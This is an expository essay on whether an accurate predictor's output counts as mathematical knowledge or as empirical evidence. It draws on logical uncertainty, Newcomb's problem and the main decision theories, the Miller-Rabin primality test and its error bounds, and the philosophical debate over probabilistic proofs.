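# Whether highly accurate predictions of an agent count as mathematical knowledge or as empirical evidence

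## The question and the terms it needs

In decision theory, a predictor is any person, machine or procedure that states in advance what an agent will choose. Suppose the predictor is a computer program. It takes in a full description of how an agent makes decisions and of the situation the agent is about to face, then prints the option it predicts the agent will choose. When 1,000 of its predictions were checked against what happened, 999 were right. Today the program prints "accept" for an agent who is still deciding whether to take a job offer.

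One can treat that output as the answer to a mathematical question or as empirical evidence. An agent's decision procedure is a rule that leads from a situation to a choice, so it is a mathematical function. What the function yields for this job offer is then the same kind of question as what 6,288 plus 1,048 comes to, and the program's answer is almost certainly correct. Alternatively, the program is a physical device, like a fuel gauge. Its readings have matched the facts nearly every time, so its output is strong evidence about what she will do.

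Both readings support about the same confidence that she will accept, roughly 99.9%, so the difference hardly matters to a bystander who only wants to bet on her answer. It matters to anyone who draws further conclusions from the prediction or asks what would have followed if the program had printed "refuse", and to the agent herself.

### Not knowing the input, and not knowing the computation

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in *Logical Induction*, a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Their example is a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs but not what will appear on the output wire. She may not know the input, because it depended on a coin toss she did not see. Her uncertainty is then empirical, meaning that it is about the state of the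 world, and she has to look at the coin to resolve it. Or perhaps the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and she has not worked it out. Her uncertainty is then logical, meaning that it is about what follows from facts she already has, and she could resolve it with enough calculation and no further observation.

Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, in the sense that any statement implies a mathematical truth. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of φ as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that the probability of φ must be zero. She therefore cannot assign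 φ a probability of about one in ten, as a real person who has not looked up the digit would.

Simply allowing probabilities between zero and one for mathematical claims also leads to trouble. *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference page on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to reasoning, shows this with a bet. Someone gives a probability of one half to the claim that the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). One of the two possible answers, odd or even, is false, and in logic a mathematical falsehood implies anything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. She has given that falsehood a probability of one half, so by her own probabilities the bet is worth at least half a billion dollars.

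In practice, most doubts combine empirical and mathematical uncertainty. An observer of the job offer may not know whether a rival firm has called the agent, and may also not have worked out how her decision procedure would respond to such a call. The program can go wrong because its starting description is inaccurate or because of an error in the computation.

"Logical" describes what the doubt is about, though, and leaves open how one settles it. People often learn mathematical facts by observation. The encyclopedia article *Knowledge, A Priori* lists counting objects, reading a textbook, asking a mathematician and consulting a computer among the empirical sources that philosophers have proposed. It also reports Saul Kripke and Philip Kitcher's view that a person may know from experience something she could have known a priori, that is, without relying on experience. So the program's "accept"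 can concern a mathematical fact and still be an observation for whoever reads it. Two of Garrabrant and colleagues' standards for good reasoning fit this position. A reasoner with nothing better to go on should give a mathematical claim a probability equal to the frequency with which similar claims turn out true, and she should avoid extreme confidence where she has no proof. By those standards, a record of 999 in 1,000 is a good reason to be 99.9% sure of a mathematical fact. People still dispute how one may use a fact believed on such evidence.

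### Wrong once in a thousand

An error rate is the share of answers that are wrong, and the phrase means nothing until one says what one is counting over.

A randomised algorithm makes random choices while it runs, so its answer on a fixed input can vary. Running it many times on that input might show that about one run in a thousand gives the wrong answer. A deterministic program makes no random choices, so repeated runs give the same answer, and its error rate on any single input is either zero or 100%.

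Computer scientists therefore measure a deterministic program's errors across its inputs. *Average-Case Complexity* defines a heuristic algorithm as one whose probability of failure does not exceed a set limit when the inputs come from a stated distribution. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012), which explicitly excludes randomised algorithms, counts the inputs of a given length on which the program's answer is wrong.

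A toy program shows how much these two ways of counting can differ. It is meant to print whether a whole number from 0 to 999 is even or odd, and it is correct for every number except 412, for which it prints "odd". Its chance of error on a number picked at random is one in a thousand, but it is always wrong on 412. A second program always works out the right answer but, in one run out of a thousand, at random, prints the opposite. Its error rate is also one in a thousand. A user who cares about 412 can run this second program three times and take the majority answer, which cuts her risk of error to about three in a million. Repeating the first program doesn't reduce her risk, because it is deterministic and prints "odd" for 412 every time.

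A rate over inputs also depends on what people ask. If half of all queries concern the number 412, the deterministic program is wrong half the time, even though its code is unchanged.

When a predictor forecasts human choices, its accuracy is usually measured across people, so a high overall rate can again hide failures in a particular group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far her blood pressure will fall, with 95% reliability across all potential patients. The doctor could be wrong about every patient under 25 and still meet that figure by being right about enough older patients. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports an audit of a standard method for putting ranges around forecasts in Alzheimer's disease, where the ranges should contain the true outcome for a chosen share of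 patients. The ranges met that target overall, but they covered too few high-risk patients in 57 of the 68 combinations of high-risk subgroup, forecasting model and target that the audit examined. With a target of 90%, they contained the true outcome for only 83% of the patients with the more severe scores on one dementia scale. An error rate of one in a thousand limits how large a neglected group can be, but in a city of a million people a predictor could still be wrong about the same thousand residents every time.

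The job-offer program's record of 999 in 1,000 could come from one agent watched a thousand times or from a thousand agents watched once each, and the one failure could be a random slip or the equivalent of 412. The record is also only a sample. If the 1,000 checks were independent and the true error rate was constant, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from roughly 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. Mathematicians can prove a limit on the error of some randomised algorithms from their design, without a sample, but nobody can do that for a predictor known only by its successes.

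### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

The best-known puzzle about predictors is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent stands before two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that she would leave the $1,000 behind. She knows all of this, and the predictor has gone. The payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets them out, are these:

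| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column, but nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000.

Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, ignoring what the act merely indicates. Its adherents weight each possible state of the world by the probability that it would hold if the agent performed the act. In Newcomb's problem they take both boxes, because nothing the agent does now can change what is in them.

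Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything it indicates. Its adherents weigh each state by its probability conditional on the act. They take one box because doing so is very good news about its contents.

Functional decision theory (Yudkowsky and Soares, *Functional Decision Theory*, 2017) is the view that an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is computed. If the predictor made the forecast by working through an accurate model of the agent, the forecast and her choice both contain that output, so an agent who follows the theory takes one box.

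The evidential and functional theorists thus agree on the act but rely on different facts. A track record is enough for the evidential theorist, while the functional theorist also needs to know something about how the predictor works, and the usual statements of the problem give little detail about that. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who has been right in 99% of similar cases. In the online essay *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor is a visiting superintelligence that has been right on all 100 observed occasions. These figures describe a series of cases and need not hold for the person now looking at the boxes. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) works out a version in which the predictor sorts participants into categories and has a fixed overall accuracy. A participant who knows her own category and how the predictor treats it no longer faces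 a genuine Newcomb problem, because her choice gives her no further evidence about the box.

### Four places where the readings can part

A mathematician who has proved a thousand theorems can join them into one long statement, and that statement is also a theorem. Joining a thousand outputs, each 99.9% likely to be right, can give a statement that is much less likely to be right, depending on the kind of error. If the errors are independent, the chance that all thousand outputs are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the outputs are the deterministic even-or-odd program's answers for every number from 0 to 999, the chance is zero because the program gets 412 wrong, even though a user who does not know about that error would rightly trust each answer to 99.9%. If the errors all occur together, say on the one day in a thousand when the power supply fails, the chance stays at 99.9%.

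A further question is whether the program's answer, "accept", still holds when one reasons about a case in which it printed "refuse". Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the term observation counterfactual for imagining that one had observed something else, in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about. If one imagines a fuel gauge reading empty, one also imagines that the tank is probably empty. But 6,288 plus 1,048 is still 7,336 even if one imagines somebody writing down another number. According to LessWrong's page, one can picture a coin landing on its other side, but a world with different mathematical facts is hard to picture. Someone who treats "accept" as an established mathematical answer should therefore keep it fixed in the imagined case and conclude that the program has made one of its rare mistakes there. If they treat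 it as evidence instead, they should conclude that the agent would probably refuse in that case.

The agent may also ask whether the prediction varies with her own choice. Suppose the program ran yesterday and its printout is in a sealed envelope. Nothing she does today can change a gauge reading taken yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, compare the predictor's model and the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, perhaps of different design, which must agree on a sum if both are working. On this view, an agent who imagines herself refusing must also imagine "refuse" on the printout. An imperfect model's prediction still depends on her choice, but less closely, and how much less is unclear. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over an exact copy of herself and that this control drops off sharply for rougher models, but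 they immediately ask how that would work.

The comparison with calculators also implies that if the agent's procedure yields "accept" for this offer, it does so by logical necessity. Imagining that it yields "refuse" is then as much imagining an impossibility as imagining that a sum has a different answer. Oddly, this reading makes the prediction as fixed as arithmetic and yet dependent on her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and they call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

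The last question is whether an agent who follows policies chosen in advance should update on the prediction. Updateless choice means following the policy that looked best before an observation was made, instead of deciding afresh after it. A card game in Demski and Garrabrant shows why an agent might want to choose this way. Alice draws a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob, who has an incentive to be honest, then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, *p* is zero and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, *p* stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice therefore keeps a low card hidden, even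 though showing it at that moment would save her money.

Such a policy needs a list of the possibilities that were open in advance, and the two readings give different lists. If the program's output is evidence, "accept" and "refuse" were both open, and a sensible policy covers both. If the output is the answer to a mathematical question, the agent's earlier self was unsure only because she had not done the computation, and a perfect reasoner would have had only one case to plan for. This raises the question of whether the agent should keep to a plan she made when she knew less mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant list combining updateless choice with logical uncertainty among the major open problems of decision theory. The online essay *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* treats updateless decision theories (UDTs) as an extreme case in which requiring consistency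 can interfere with learning.

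## A test for prime numbers with an error bound of one in a thousand

Whether 221 is a prime number is a purely mathematical question. A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly, so anyone can answer the question by trying every smaller number above 1 as a divisor. No computer could finish that search for a number with 300 digits, so people use faster algorithms. One of the most widely used, the Miller-Rabin test, can give a wrong answer. Gary Miller published a version without random choices in 1976, and Michael Rabin turned it into a randomised algorithm in 1980.

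The test is a simpler case than the job-offer program. Its answer concerns a mathematical fact, which no agent can change by deciding differently, and we know the limit on its error from a theorem rather than from a record of successes. If it is still hard to say what kind of grounds a fallible answer provides, the difficulty can't come from anything peculiar to predicting people.

### How the test works

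The test uses two facts about remainders. Let n be an odd prime and let a, called the base, be any whole number from 1 to n − 1. Then a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when one divides it by n. Also, if the square of a number leaves remainder 1, the number itself leaves either 1 or n − 1. One round of the test on an odd number n goes like this:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd. This gives n − 1 = 2^s × d, with d odd.
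2. Pick a base a at random and find the remainder of a^d.
3. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round.
4. Otherwise square the remainder, up to s − 1 times, reducing it by n each time. If n − 1 turns up, n passes. If it never does, n is composite, meaning that it has other divisors.

If n is prime, the s squarings always end in 1, and any remainder just before the first 1 must be n − 1. So the chain of remainders either starts with 1 or contains n − 1. If it does neither, n is not prime.

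For n = 221, n − 1 is 220, or 4 × 55, so d is 55 and the test allows one squaring. Suppose the random base is 174. Its square, 30,276, leaves a remainder of 220 when divided by 221, which is equivalent to −1. Since 174^55 is 174 multiplied by 27 copies of 174², it is equivalent to −174, or 47. This is neither 1 nor 220, so the next step is to square it. The result, 2,209, also leaves a remainder of 220, so 221 passes.

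Now suppose the base is 137. By repeated squaring, 137², 137⁴, 137⁸, 137¹⁶ and 137³² leave remainders of 205, 35, 120, 35 and 120. Because 55 = 32 + 16 + 4 + 2 + 1, 137^55 leaves the same remainder as 120 × 35 × 35 × 205 × 137, namely 188. Squaring 188 gives 35,344, which leaves 205. Neither 188 nor 205 is 220, so 221 is composite. Its factors are 13 and 17, although the calculation doesn't produce them.

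The calculation with 137 proves that 221 is composite, and anyone can check it. The calculation with 174 is equally correct but proves nothing about whether 221 is prime.

An odd composite number passes the test for at most a quarter of the possible bases, according to the lecture notes in the University of Waterloo's *Randomized Computation*. The number 221, for example, passes for only six of 220 bases (1, 21, 47, 174, 200 and 220). If the user draws a base at random for each round, independently of the others, the chance that an odd composite number passes k rounds is at most 1/4^k, which is 1/1,024 for five rounds. This bound holds for every odd composite number, even one chosen to make the test fail, because the probability comes from the random choice of bases.

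### Why the bound is not the chance that an answer is wrong

The theorem limits the chance that a composite number passes five rounds to at most one in 1,024. A user who sees a number pass wants to know how likely it is to be composite. That probability can be higher than one in 1,024, because it also depends on how common composite numbers were among those she might have tested.

Suppose she needs a large prime for an encryption key and draws odd numbers of 1,024 binary digits (about 308 ordinary digits) at random. Roughly one in 355 of these is prime, so 355,000 draws will include about 1,000 primes, all of which pass. The remaining 354,000 are composite, and if each had the highest chance of passing that the theorem allows, about 346 of them would pass. About 26% of the 1,346 numbers with five passes would then be composite.

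More rounds solve the problem. Each further pass multiplies the odds in favour of "prime" by at least four, so the low starting chance soon stops mattering:

| Rounds passed | Highest chance that a composite number passes | Highest share of composites among the numbers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 26% |
| 10 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 20 | about 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 3 billion |

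The last column assumes that every composite number passes the test as often as the theorem permits, and hardly any do. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, analysed the key-maker's procedure of drawing random odd numbers of k binary digits until one passes. They showed that after a single round the chance that this number is composite is at most k² × 4^(2−√k). For k = 1,024 the square root is 32, so the limit is 2^20 × 4^−30, which equals 2^−40, or less than one in a trillion. The theorem about a quarter of the bases, used alone, gives a limit of 98.9%. They also calculated lower limits for particular sizes, such as 2^−75 for one round on numbers of 600 binary digits. *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023), on a related test, credits them with the first known result to exploit how much better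 the test does on most composite numbers than on the worst ones.

Burthe (1996), in *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test*, proved that a number drawn at random that passes t rounds of the test is composite with probability at most 1/4^t, whatever its length. Damgård and his co-authors had already shown this for numbers with 51 or more binary digits. A random number that passes five rounds therefore has at most one chance in 1,024 of being composite. Proving this requires a separate study of how rarely composite numbers have many misleading bases.

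The result also doesn't help someone who receives a number from a stranger. She doesn't know how the stranger chose it, so she can't assume a starting chance of one in 355. She can rely only on the limit of a quarter per round, which she has to combine with whatever she believes about the stranger.

The same arithmetic applies to predictors of people. Imagine a program that is wrong about one in a thousand of the agents who will accept a job offer and one in a thousand of those who will refuse. If only one agent in 355 refuses, about 26% of the program's "refuse" predictions are wrong, although 99.9% of all its predictions are right. How far to trust a particular output therefore depends on how often that output has been right.

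### Measuring evidence without a probability for the fact

The figure of one in 355 describes a way of drawing numbers. Any particular number is either prime or not, so some people will not want to assign it a probability of being prime. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) develops a framework in which they can say how strongly a pass supports the claim that the number is prime without assigning that probability.

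The two computer scientists start from a standard logic of knowledge, in which an agent knows a claim if it is true in every world she considers possible. Under this definition everyone knows every mathematical truth. To describe agents with limited powers of calculation, they also use algorithmic knowledge, which an agent has of a claim when an algorithm she relies on returns "Yes" for it. In their example, Alice has a number and uses Rabin's test to check whether it is prime. She already knows the answer in the standard sense, but explicitly she has only the test's result.

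A randomised test may return "Yes" on one run and "No" on the next for the same number, so it would be unclear what Alice knows. Halpern and Pucella treat the coin tosses as an additional input, so that the number and the tosses together determine the output. They assign probabilities to the tosses but not to the claim that the number is prime.

To measure what a "Yes" contributes, they compare how likely it would be under each hypothesis. The weight it lends to "prime" is

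P("Yes" if prime) / [P("Yes" if prime) + P("Yes" if composite)].

A prime always gets a "Yes", so the numerator is 1. Halpern and Pucella use a version of the test in which at most half the bases mislead, and they get a weight for "prime" of at least 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. If at most a quarter mislead, the weight is at least 4/5 after one round and at least 1,024/1,025 after five. A "No" gives "prime" a weight of zero.

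They apply the same measure to an ordinary empirical question. Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed. He isn't allowed to examine it, but he can have it tossed. If it lands heads, the weight for "double-headed" is again 2/3. Bob knows the exact chance of heads under each hypothesis, whereas Alice knows only a limit, because the share of misleading bases depends on number theory that she probably hasn't worked out. Otherwise, a pass in the primality test and a toss that lands heads count as evidence in the same way.

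Halpern and Pucella warn against reading a weight of 1,024/1,025 as a probability of 99.9%. A weight yields a probability only when combined with a prior, the probability one gave the claim beforehand. If the weight is w and the prior is p, the new probability is wp / [wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)]. With a prior of one in 355, five passes raise the probability of "prime" to at least 74%, which matches the 26% for "composite" above. With a prior of one half, the new probability equals the weight. Treating the error bound as the chance of a wrong answer therefore amounts to assuming that the number was as likely to be prime as not.

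Someone who has no prior can use the formula in reverse, to find how high the prior must be for a "Yes" to make the claim probable enough. Halpern and Pucella consider an algorithm that returns "Yes" with probability at least 0.999 if a claim is true and at most 0.001 if it is false. After a "Yes", the claim has a probability of at least 0.9 if its prior was at least 0.01. The user then has to judge whether the prior was that high. For a random odd number of 1,024 binary digits it was not, since only about one in 355 such numbers is prime, which gives a prior of less than 0.003.

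Alice's situation stops resembling Bob's once she knows which number she is testing. The number 221, for example, is composite in every world that obeys the laws of arithmetic, so the framework gives "composite" its full weight before she runs the test. Halpern and Pucella respond by adding what the logician Jaakko Hintikka called impossible possible worlds, where the usual laws of arithmetic do not hold. Alice may then consider a world in which 221 is prime, along with worlds in which it is composite and has various numbers of misleading bases, and a "Yes" again has a weight of at least 2/3. Bob doesn't need impossible worlds, because a coin he can't examine really could be of either sort. Treating the test's answer as evidence about a particular number therefore requires reasoning about worlds with different mathematics, even though no predictor or decision is involved.

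Their technical term for knowledge sets a very low standard. If the test draws 174 and returns "Yes", Alice "algorithmically knows" that 221 is prime, even though it is composite. Halpern and Pucella acknowledge that nothing in the definition requires such knowledge to be true. Its truth is guaranteed if the algorithm is what they call sound, meaning that its definite answers are always correct. They also prove that a claim must be true if the lowest possible weight of the evidence for it is 1. When the test finds a number composite, the weight for "composite" reaches 1, because a prime never produces that result. The weight for "prime" stays below 1 after any number of rounds, so Alice has only very strong evidence. Whether mathematicians should nevertheless accept it as knowledge is a separate dispute.

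### When the bases are only pseudorandom

Computers that run the test often get their bases from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program that stretches a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Once the seed and the number being tested are fixed, so are the bases, the remainders and the answer. Whether that answer is wrong is then a mathematical fact, as is whether the number is prime.

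The theorem about a quarter of the bases no longer gives an error bound for such a run, because it limits the number of misleading bases but not the number of seeds that lead to them. Some composite number may pass the test for all five bases that a given seed produces. With that seed, the program will be wrong about that number every time, like the even-or-odd program that always fails on 412.

Under Halpern and Pucella's formula, a "Yes" may be no evidence that a number is prime if the user knows the seed. For her, the probability of a "Yes" for a composite number is 1 if that number passes and 0 if it doesn't. The weight for "prime" is 1/(1 + 1) in the first case and 1/(1 + 0) in the second, so it could be anything from 1/2, which is no evidence, to 1. To narrow that range, she must judge how likely it is that her number is a composite that passes with this seed. She must then assign a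 probability to a mathematical fact, which she could avoid as long as the bases were random.

Such exceptions exist because no finite list of bases exposes every composite number. In 1995 the mathematician François Arnault published a composite number of 397 digits that passes the test for every base below 307. The algebra program Maple, which always used the bases 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, reported this number as prime. In 2018 Martin Albrecht and colleagues constructed composite numbers that the primality tests in many cryptographic software libraries accepted as prime. If a user receives such a number and then draws her bases at random, each round still has at least a three in four chance of exposing it.

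Fixed bases can also make the answer more certain, because within certain ranges a pass proves that the number is prime. Mathematicians have checked that base 2 alone detects every odd composite number below 2,047. For example, it detects 221, because dividing 2^55 by 221 leaves a remainder of 128, and dividing 128^2 by 221 leaves 30. The twelve primes up to 37 are enough for all numbers below 2^64.

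Miller's original version would extend this to numbers of any size. It tries every base up to 2(ln n)², about a million for a number of 1,024 binary digits, and it never errs if the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of primes, is true. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic claimed a proof of that conjecture in November 2026. The Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups have declared "full confidence" in his proof of the original, narrower hypothesis, though it faces further scrutiny. A user of Miller's version should be exactly as sure that a number that passes is prime as she is of the conjecture, and running the program again would not make her surer.

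No such theorem covers an ordinary pseudorandom run on a large number. In *More on conclusiveness of proofs*, a contribution to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Fallis (1997) argues that a generator is about as good as true randomness if we have good reason to think it picks exposing bases just as often. He then asks what that reason could be, and asks the same about radioactive decay and coin flips. He answers that scientists have good theoretical grounds for trusting the physical processes, though no direct experimental confirmation, and that they accept many other assumptions in the same way. For a deterministic generator, experience with earlier runs can take the place of a physical theory. A reasoner who rests her confidence on how often such runs have erred is judging a mathematical question by track record, as Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction does systematically.

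True randomness does not remove the logical uncertainty either. Fallis was replying to Randy Pollack's objection that random choices, once written down, could just as well have been selected to give the desired result. For example, a dishonest person could present a record of testing 221 in five rounds, with the bases 21, 47, 174, 200 and 220. Every calculation would be correct, and 221 would pass each time. Five randomly drawn bases would all mislead only about once in 66 million attempts, but the record would look the same if they did. A user who reads the record has all the inputs, so she could settle by calculation alone whether these bases mislead, wherever they came from. If she knows that they were drawn at random, she also knows that they were unlikely to mislead, and can use the theorem to work out how unlikely. With a pseudorandom generator, she has to assume that this seed is no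 worse than most.

The source of the bases also affects what she can say about other outcomes. Suppose 221 has passed a round with base 174. If coin tosses produced that base, they could easily have produced 137 instead, and the test would then have shown that 221 is composite. She can imagine this without changing any arithmetic. If a generator produced 174 from a fixed seed, she can still imagine a different seed. But if she keeps the seed and program fixed and imagines that the run showed 221 to be composite, she is imagining that a calculation had a different result.

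## Whether a probabilistic test can give mathematical knowledge

Engineers routinely build encryption keys from numbers that have passed many rounds of the Miller-Rabin primality test. A composite number has less than one chance in 10^30 of passing fifty rounds. Yet mathematicians will not add a number that has only passed this test to their list of the largest known primes until someone has proved deductively that it is prime.

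Philosophers call a run of a randomised algorithm a probabilistic proof when someone offers it as grounds for a mathematical claim and the chance of error has a known bound. Don Fallis, who has written about such proofs since 1997, thinks mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject them. An epistemic reason concerns gaining truths and avoiding errors, rather than a taste for elegance or a need for research grants. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Fallis even suggested that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, should publish results established this way.

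### Fallis's argument

Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, asks which aims could explain the rejection. One can set out his argument like this:

- Mathematicians accept deductive proofs that are very long, leave out steps or rely on computers.
- Some of these proofs are more likely to be wrong than a good probabilistic proof.
- No other epistemic aim gives them a satisfying reason to accept all those proofs and reject every probabilistic one.
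- Without such an aim, the rejection has no epistemic ground.

His main example of an accepted proof is trial division, which divides n by every number up to its square root. He reasons that this takes far more calculations than the Miller-Rabin test, so there are more opportunities for a slip. Most slips would be harmless, because only a mistake at a number that divides n can make a composite n look prime. But a single mistake there may be enough. Suppose n is the product of two different ten-digit primes, and a computer gets one division in a trillion wrong. The only divisor it tries is the smaller prime, so it will miss that divisor and declare n prime about once in a trillion attempts. The chance that n passes thirty rounds of Miller-Rabin through bad luck is below one in 10^18, and a slip in one of those rounds would almost always make n fail. So Fallis's conclusion holds, although his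 reasoning needs adjusting.

Longer proofs are more likely to contain errors. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the error in Alfred Kempe's supposed proof that four colours suffice for any map. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, a central result of algebra, runs to about 10,000 pages, and nobody has followed all of it. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, grants that the proof almost certainly contains invalid steps, though experts could probably repair them. Shipman (1997), in *Reply to Machover on Conclusiveness*, points out that the proof behind Rabin's algorithm is quite easy, so any theorem with a much harder proof is less certain than the primality of a number that has passed enough rounds of the test. Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, calls this the reliability argument.

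Fallis also considers aims other than reliability. Mathematicians might want to be able to find their mistakes later, and they can reread a deductive proof. But rereading can fail to find a mistake, as when two groups of topologists announced contradictory results and careful checking found no fault in either proof. Someone who doubts the result of a primality test can repeat it with more randomly chosen bases. Mathematicians also value understanding, but trial division provides hardly any and still counts as proof.

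A deductive proof guarantees its conclusion if nobody has made a mistake, but a probabilistic proof can mislead even if every calculation is right. Fallis admits this but finds it an unsatisfying explanation for treating the two differently, because people do make mistakes and so never have the guarantee in practice. Easwaran reports that Fallis has also argued that many published proofs don't offer the guarantee. Kurt Gödel, for example, first published his second incompleteness theorem without a full proof.

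Critics have attacked different steps of the argument. Neil Tennant denied that the two methods are comparable, holding that inductive evidence for a mathematical claim is epistemically inferior to deductive proof. Fallis (1998), in *More on probabilistic proof*, replied that this inferiority should not be assumed. Easwaran accepts all the claims about reliability but thinks Fallis has overlooked an aim. Yacin Hamami argues that a highly reliable belief can still fall short of knowledge, so comparing error rates does not settle whether a probabilistic test can give mathematical knowledge.

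### Proofs that convince from the page alone

Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a competent expert will come to believe its conclusion just by considering its steps. A published record of a probabilistic primality test is not transferable. The author knows she drew the bases at random, but a reader with the same list and calculations can't rule out that she picked misleading ones, as in the dishonest record for 221. The information the reader lacks is empirical, because it concerns how the author chose the bases.

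In a comment on *Deductive proofs*, a blog post about his paper, Easwaran adds that mathematicians learn a great deal by taking one another's word. Transferability ensures only that no accepted result depends on such testimony. The post traces deductive proof back to debates in ancient Greece, in which a speaker had to convince an opponent who was resisting the conclusion.

When a proof lacks transferability, experts who can't follow it have only its author's word that it works. Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture, a major open question in number theory, is an example. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023), he claimed a proof in 2012 that ran to more than 500 pages, and nearly all other mathematicians found it impossible to follow. Two who later translated large parts of it into familiar terms reported an unfixable gap. Mochizuki replied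 that they had failed to understand him.

Easwaran considers computer proofs transferable in principle but borderline. An example is the proof of the four-colour theorem that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published in 1976, which included calculations only a computer could carry out. Such a proof is transferable because a reader with the code can run it again, get the same steps and inspect any of them. Mathematicians have also treated computer proofs as borderline, which Easwaran thinks supports his account. The *Annals of Mathematics* spent several years reviewing Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and then accepted only the part that didn't use a computer. *Probabilistic proofs*, another mailing-list message, disputes that the difference between computer proofs and probabilistic tests matters. The only differences it finds between a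 tested prime and the Appel-Haken proof are that the prime carries a risk of bad luck of at most 2^−1000 and that the proof is much more complex to verify.

In 1997 Fallis discussed a method much further from a proof on paper. It uses DNA to test whether some route through a network visits every point exactly once. The experimenter makes DNA strands to represent the points and links, mixes them so that they join into chains, and removes every chain that has the wrong length or lacks a point. Any chain that remains represents such a route. If none remains, there is very probably no such route. The answer to the mathematical question then comes from a chemical process, and, as Easwaran stresses, the intermediate stages contain no inferences that a reader could check.

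Easwaran argues that taking the bases from a fixed public list, such as successive digits of pi, may not remove the need to trust the author, because she may still be able to choose the number being tested. If her theorem requires only that some member of a large set be prime, she can search the set for a composite number that passes the test with those bases.

A live public draw would prevent this as well. Suppose she announces the number on Monday and a state lottery draws the bases on Tuesday. Anyone who followed both events can be convinced without trusting her. But a reader who finds the paper twenty years later has to rely on records of which event came first, because the order can't be worked out from the calculations. The public draw makes the evidence more secure, but part of it is still empirical.

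The reader could also draw new bases and run the test herself. Easwaran regards this as repeating an experiment, since she goes through different steps and obtains her own evidence. He calls such results reproducible rather than transferable, and leaves open whether mathematicians should insist on more than reproducibility.

Fallis (2013, first published 2011), in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, accepts that he had considered only the aims of individuals. He argues that the collective aims served by transferability still do not explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely. The reproducibility of probabilistic tests gives his reply some support. If the community wants results its members can check without trusting anyone, a test each of them can repeat in moments seems to meet that need better than a 10,000-page proof nobody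 has read in full. Easwaran's account is more convincing as a description of what mathematicians accept than as a justification of their standard.

### Hamami's lottery argument

Hamami's objection applies even to someone who drew the bases herself. Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* (2022), argues as follows:

1. Suppose a woman has run the test on n, n has passed every round, and she thereby knows that n is prime.
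2. She also knows the theorem that no base exposes a prime as composite.
3. She can therefore deduce, and so know, that the next base she draws will not expose n.
4. Her only grounds for this are probabilistic, like those of a ticket-holder who believes from the odds alone that her ticket will lose.
5. The ticket-holder does not know that her ticket will lose, so the woman does not know that n is prime.

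Most epistemologists accept that the ticket-holder lacks knowledge. If she knew her ticket would lose, she could say so flatly and throw it away. Keith DeRose showed that this doesn't depend on the lottery having a guaranteed winner. In his example, a billionaire gives numbered tickets to a million people and draws one number out of 100 million, so the chance that anybody wins is 1%. It still seems wrong to say that a ticket-holder knows she has lost.

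Defenders of probabilistic proofs can reply that the test result depends on whether n is prime, while the ticket-holder has the same evidence whether her ticket wins or loses. If n had been composite, one of the bases would almost certainly have shown this. Easwaran makes this point, and Paseau (2023) makes it about the best non-deductive evidence in general in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*.

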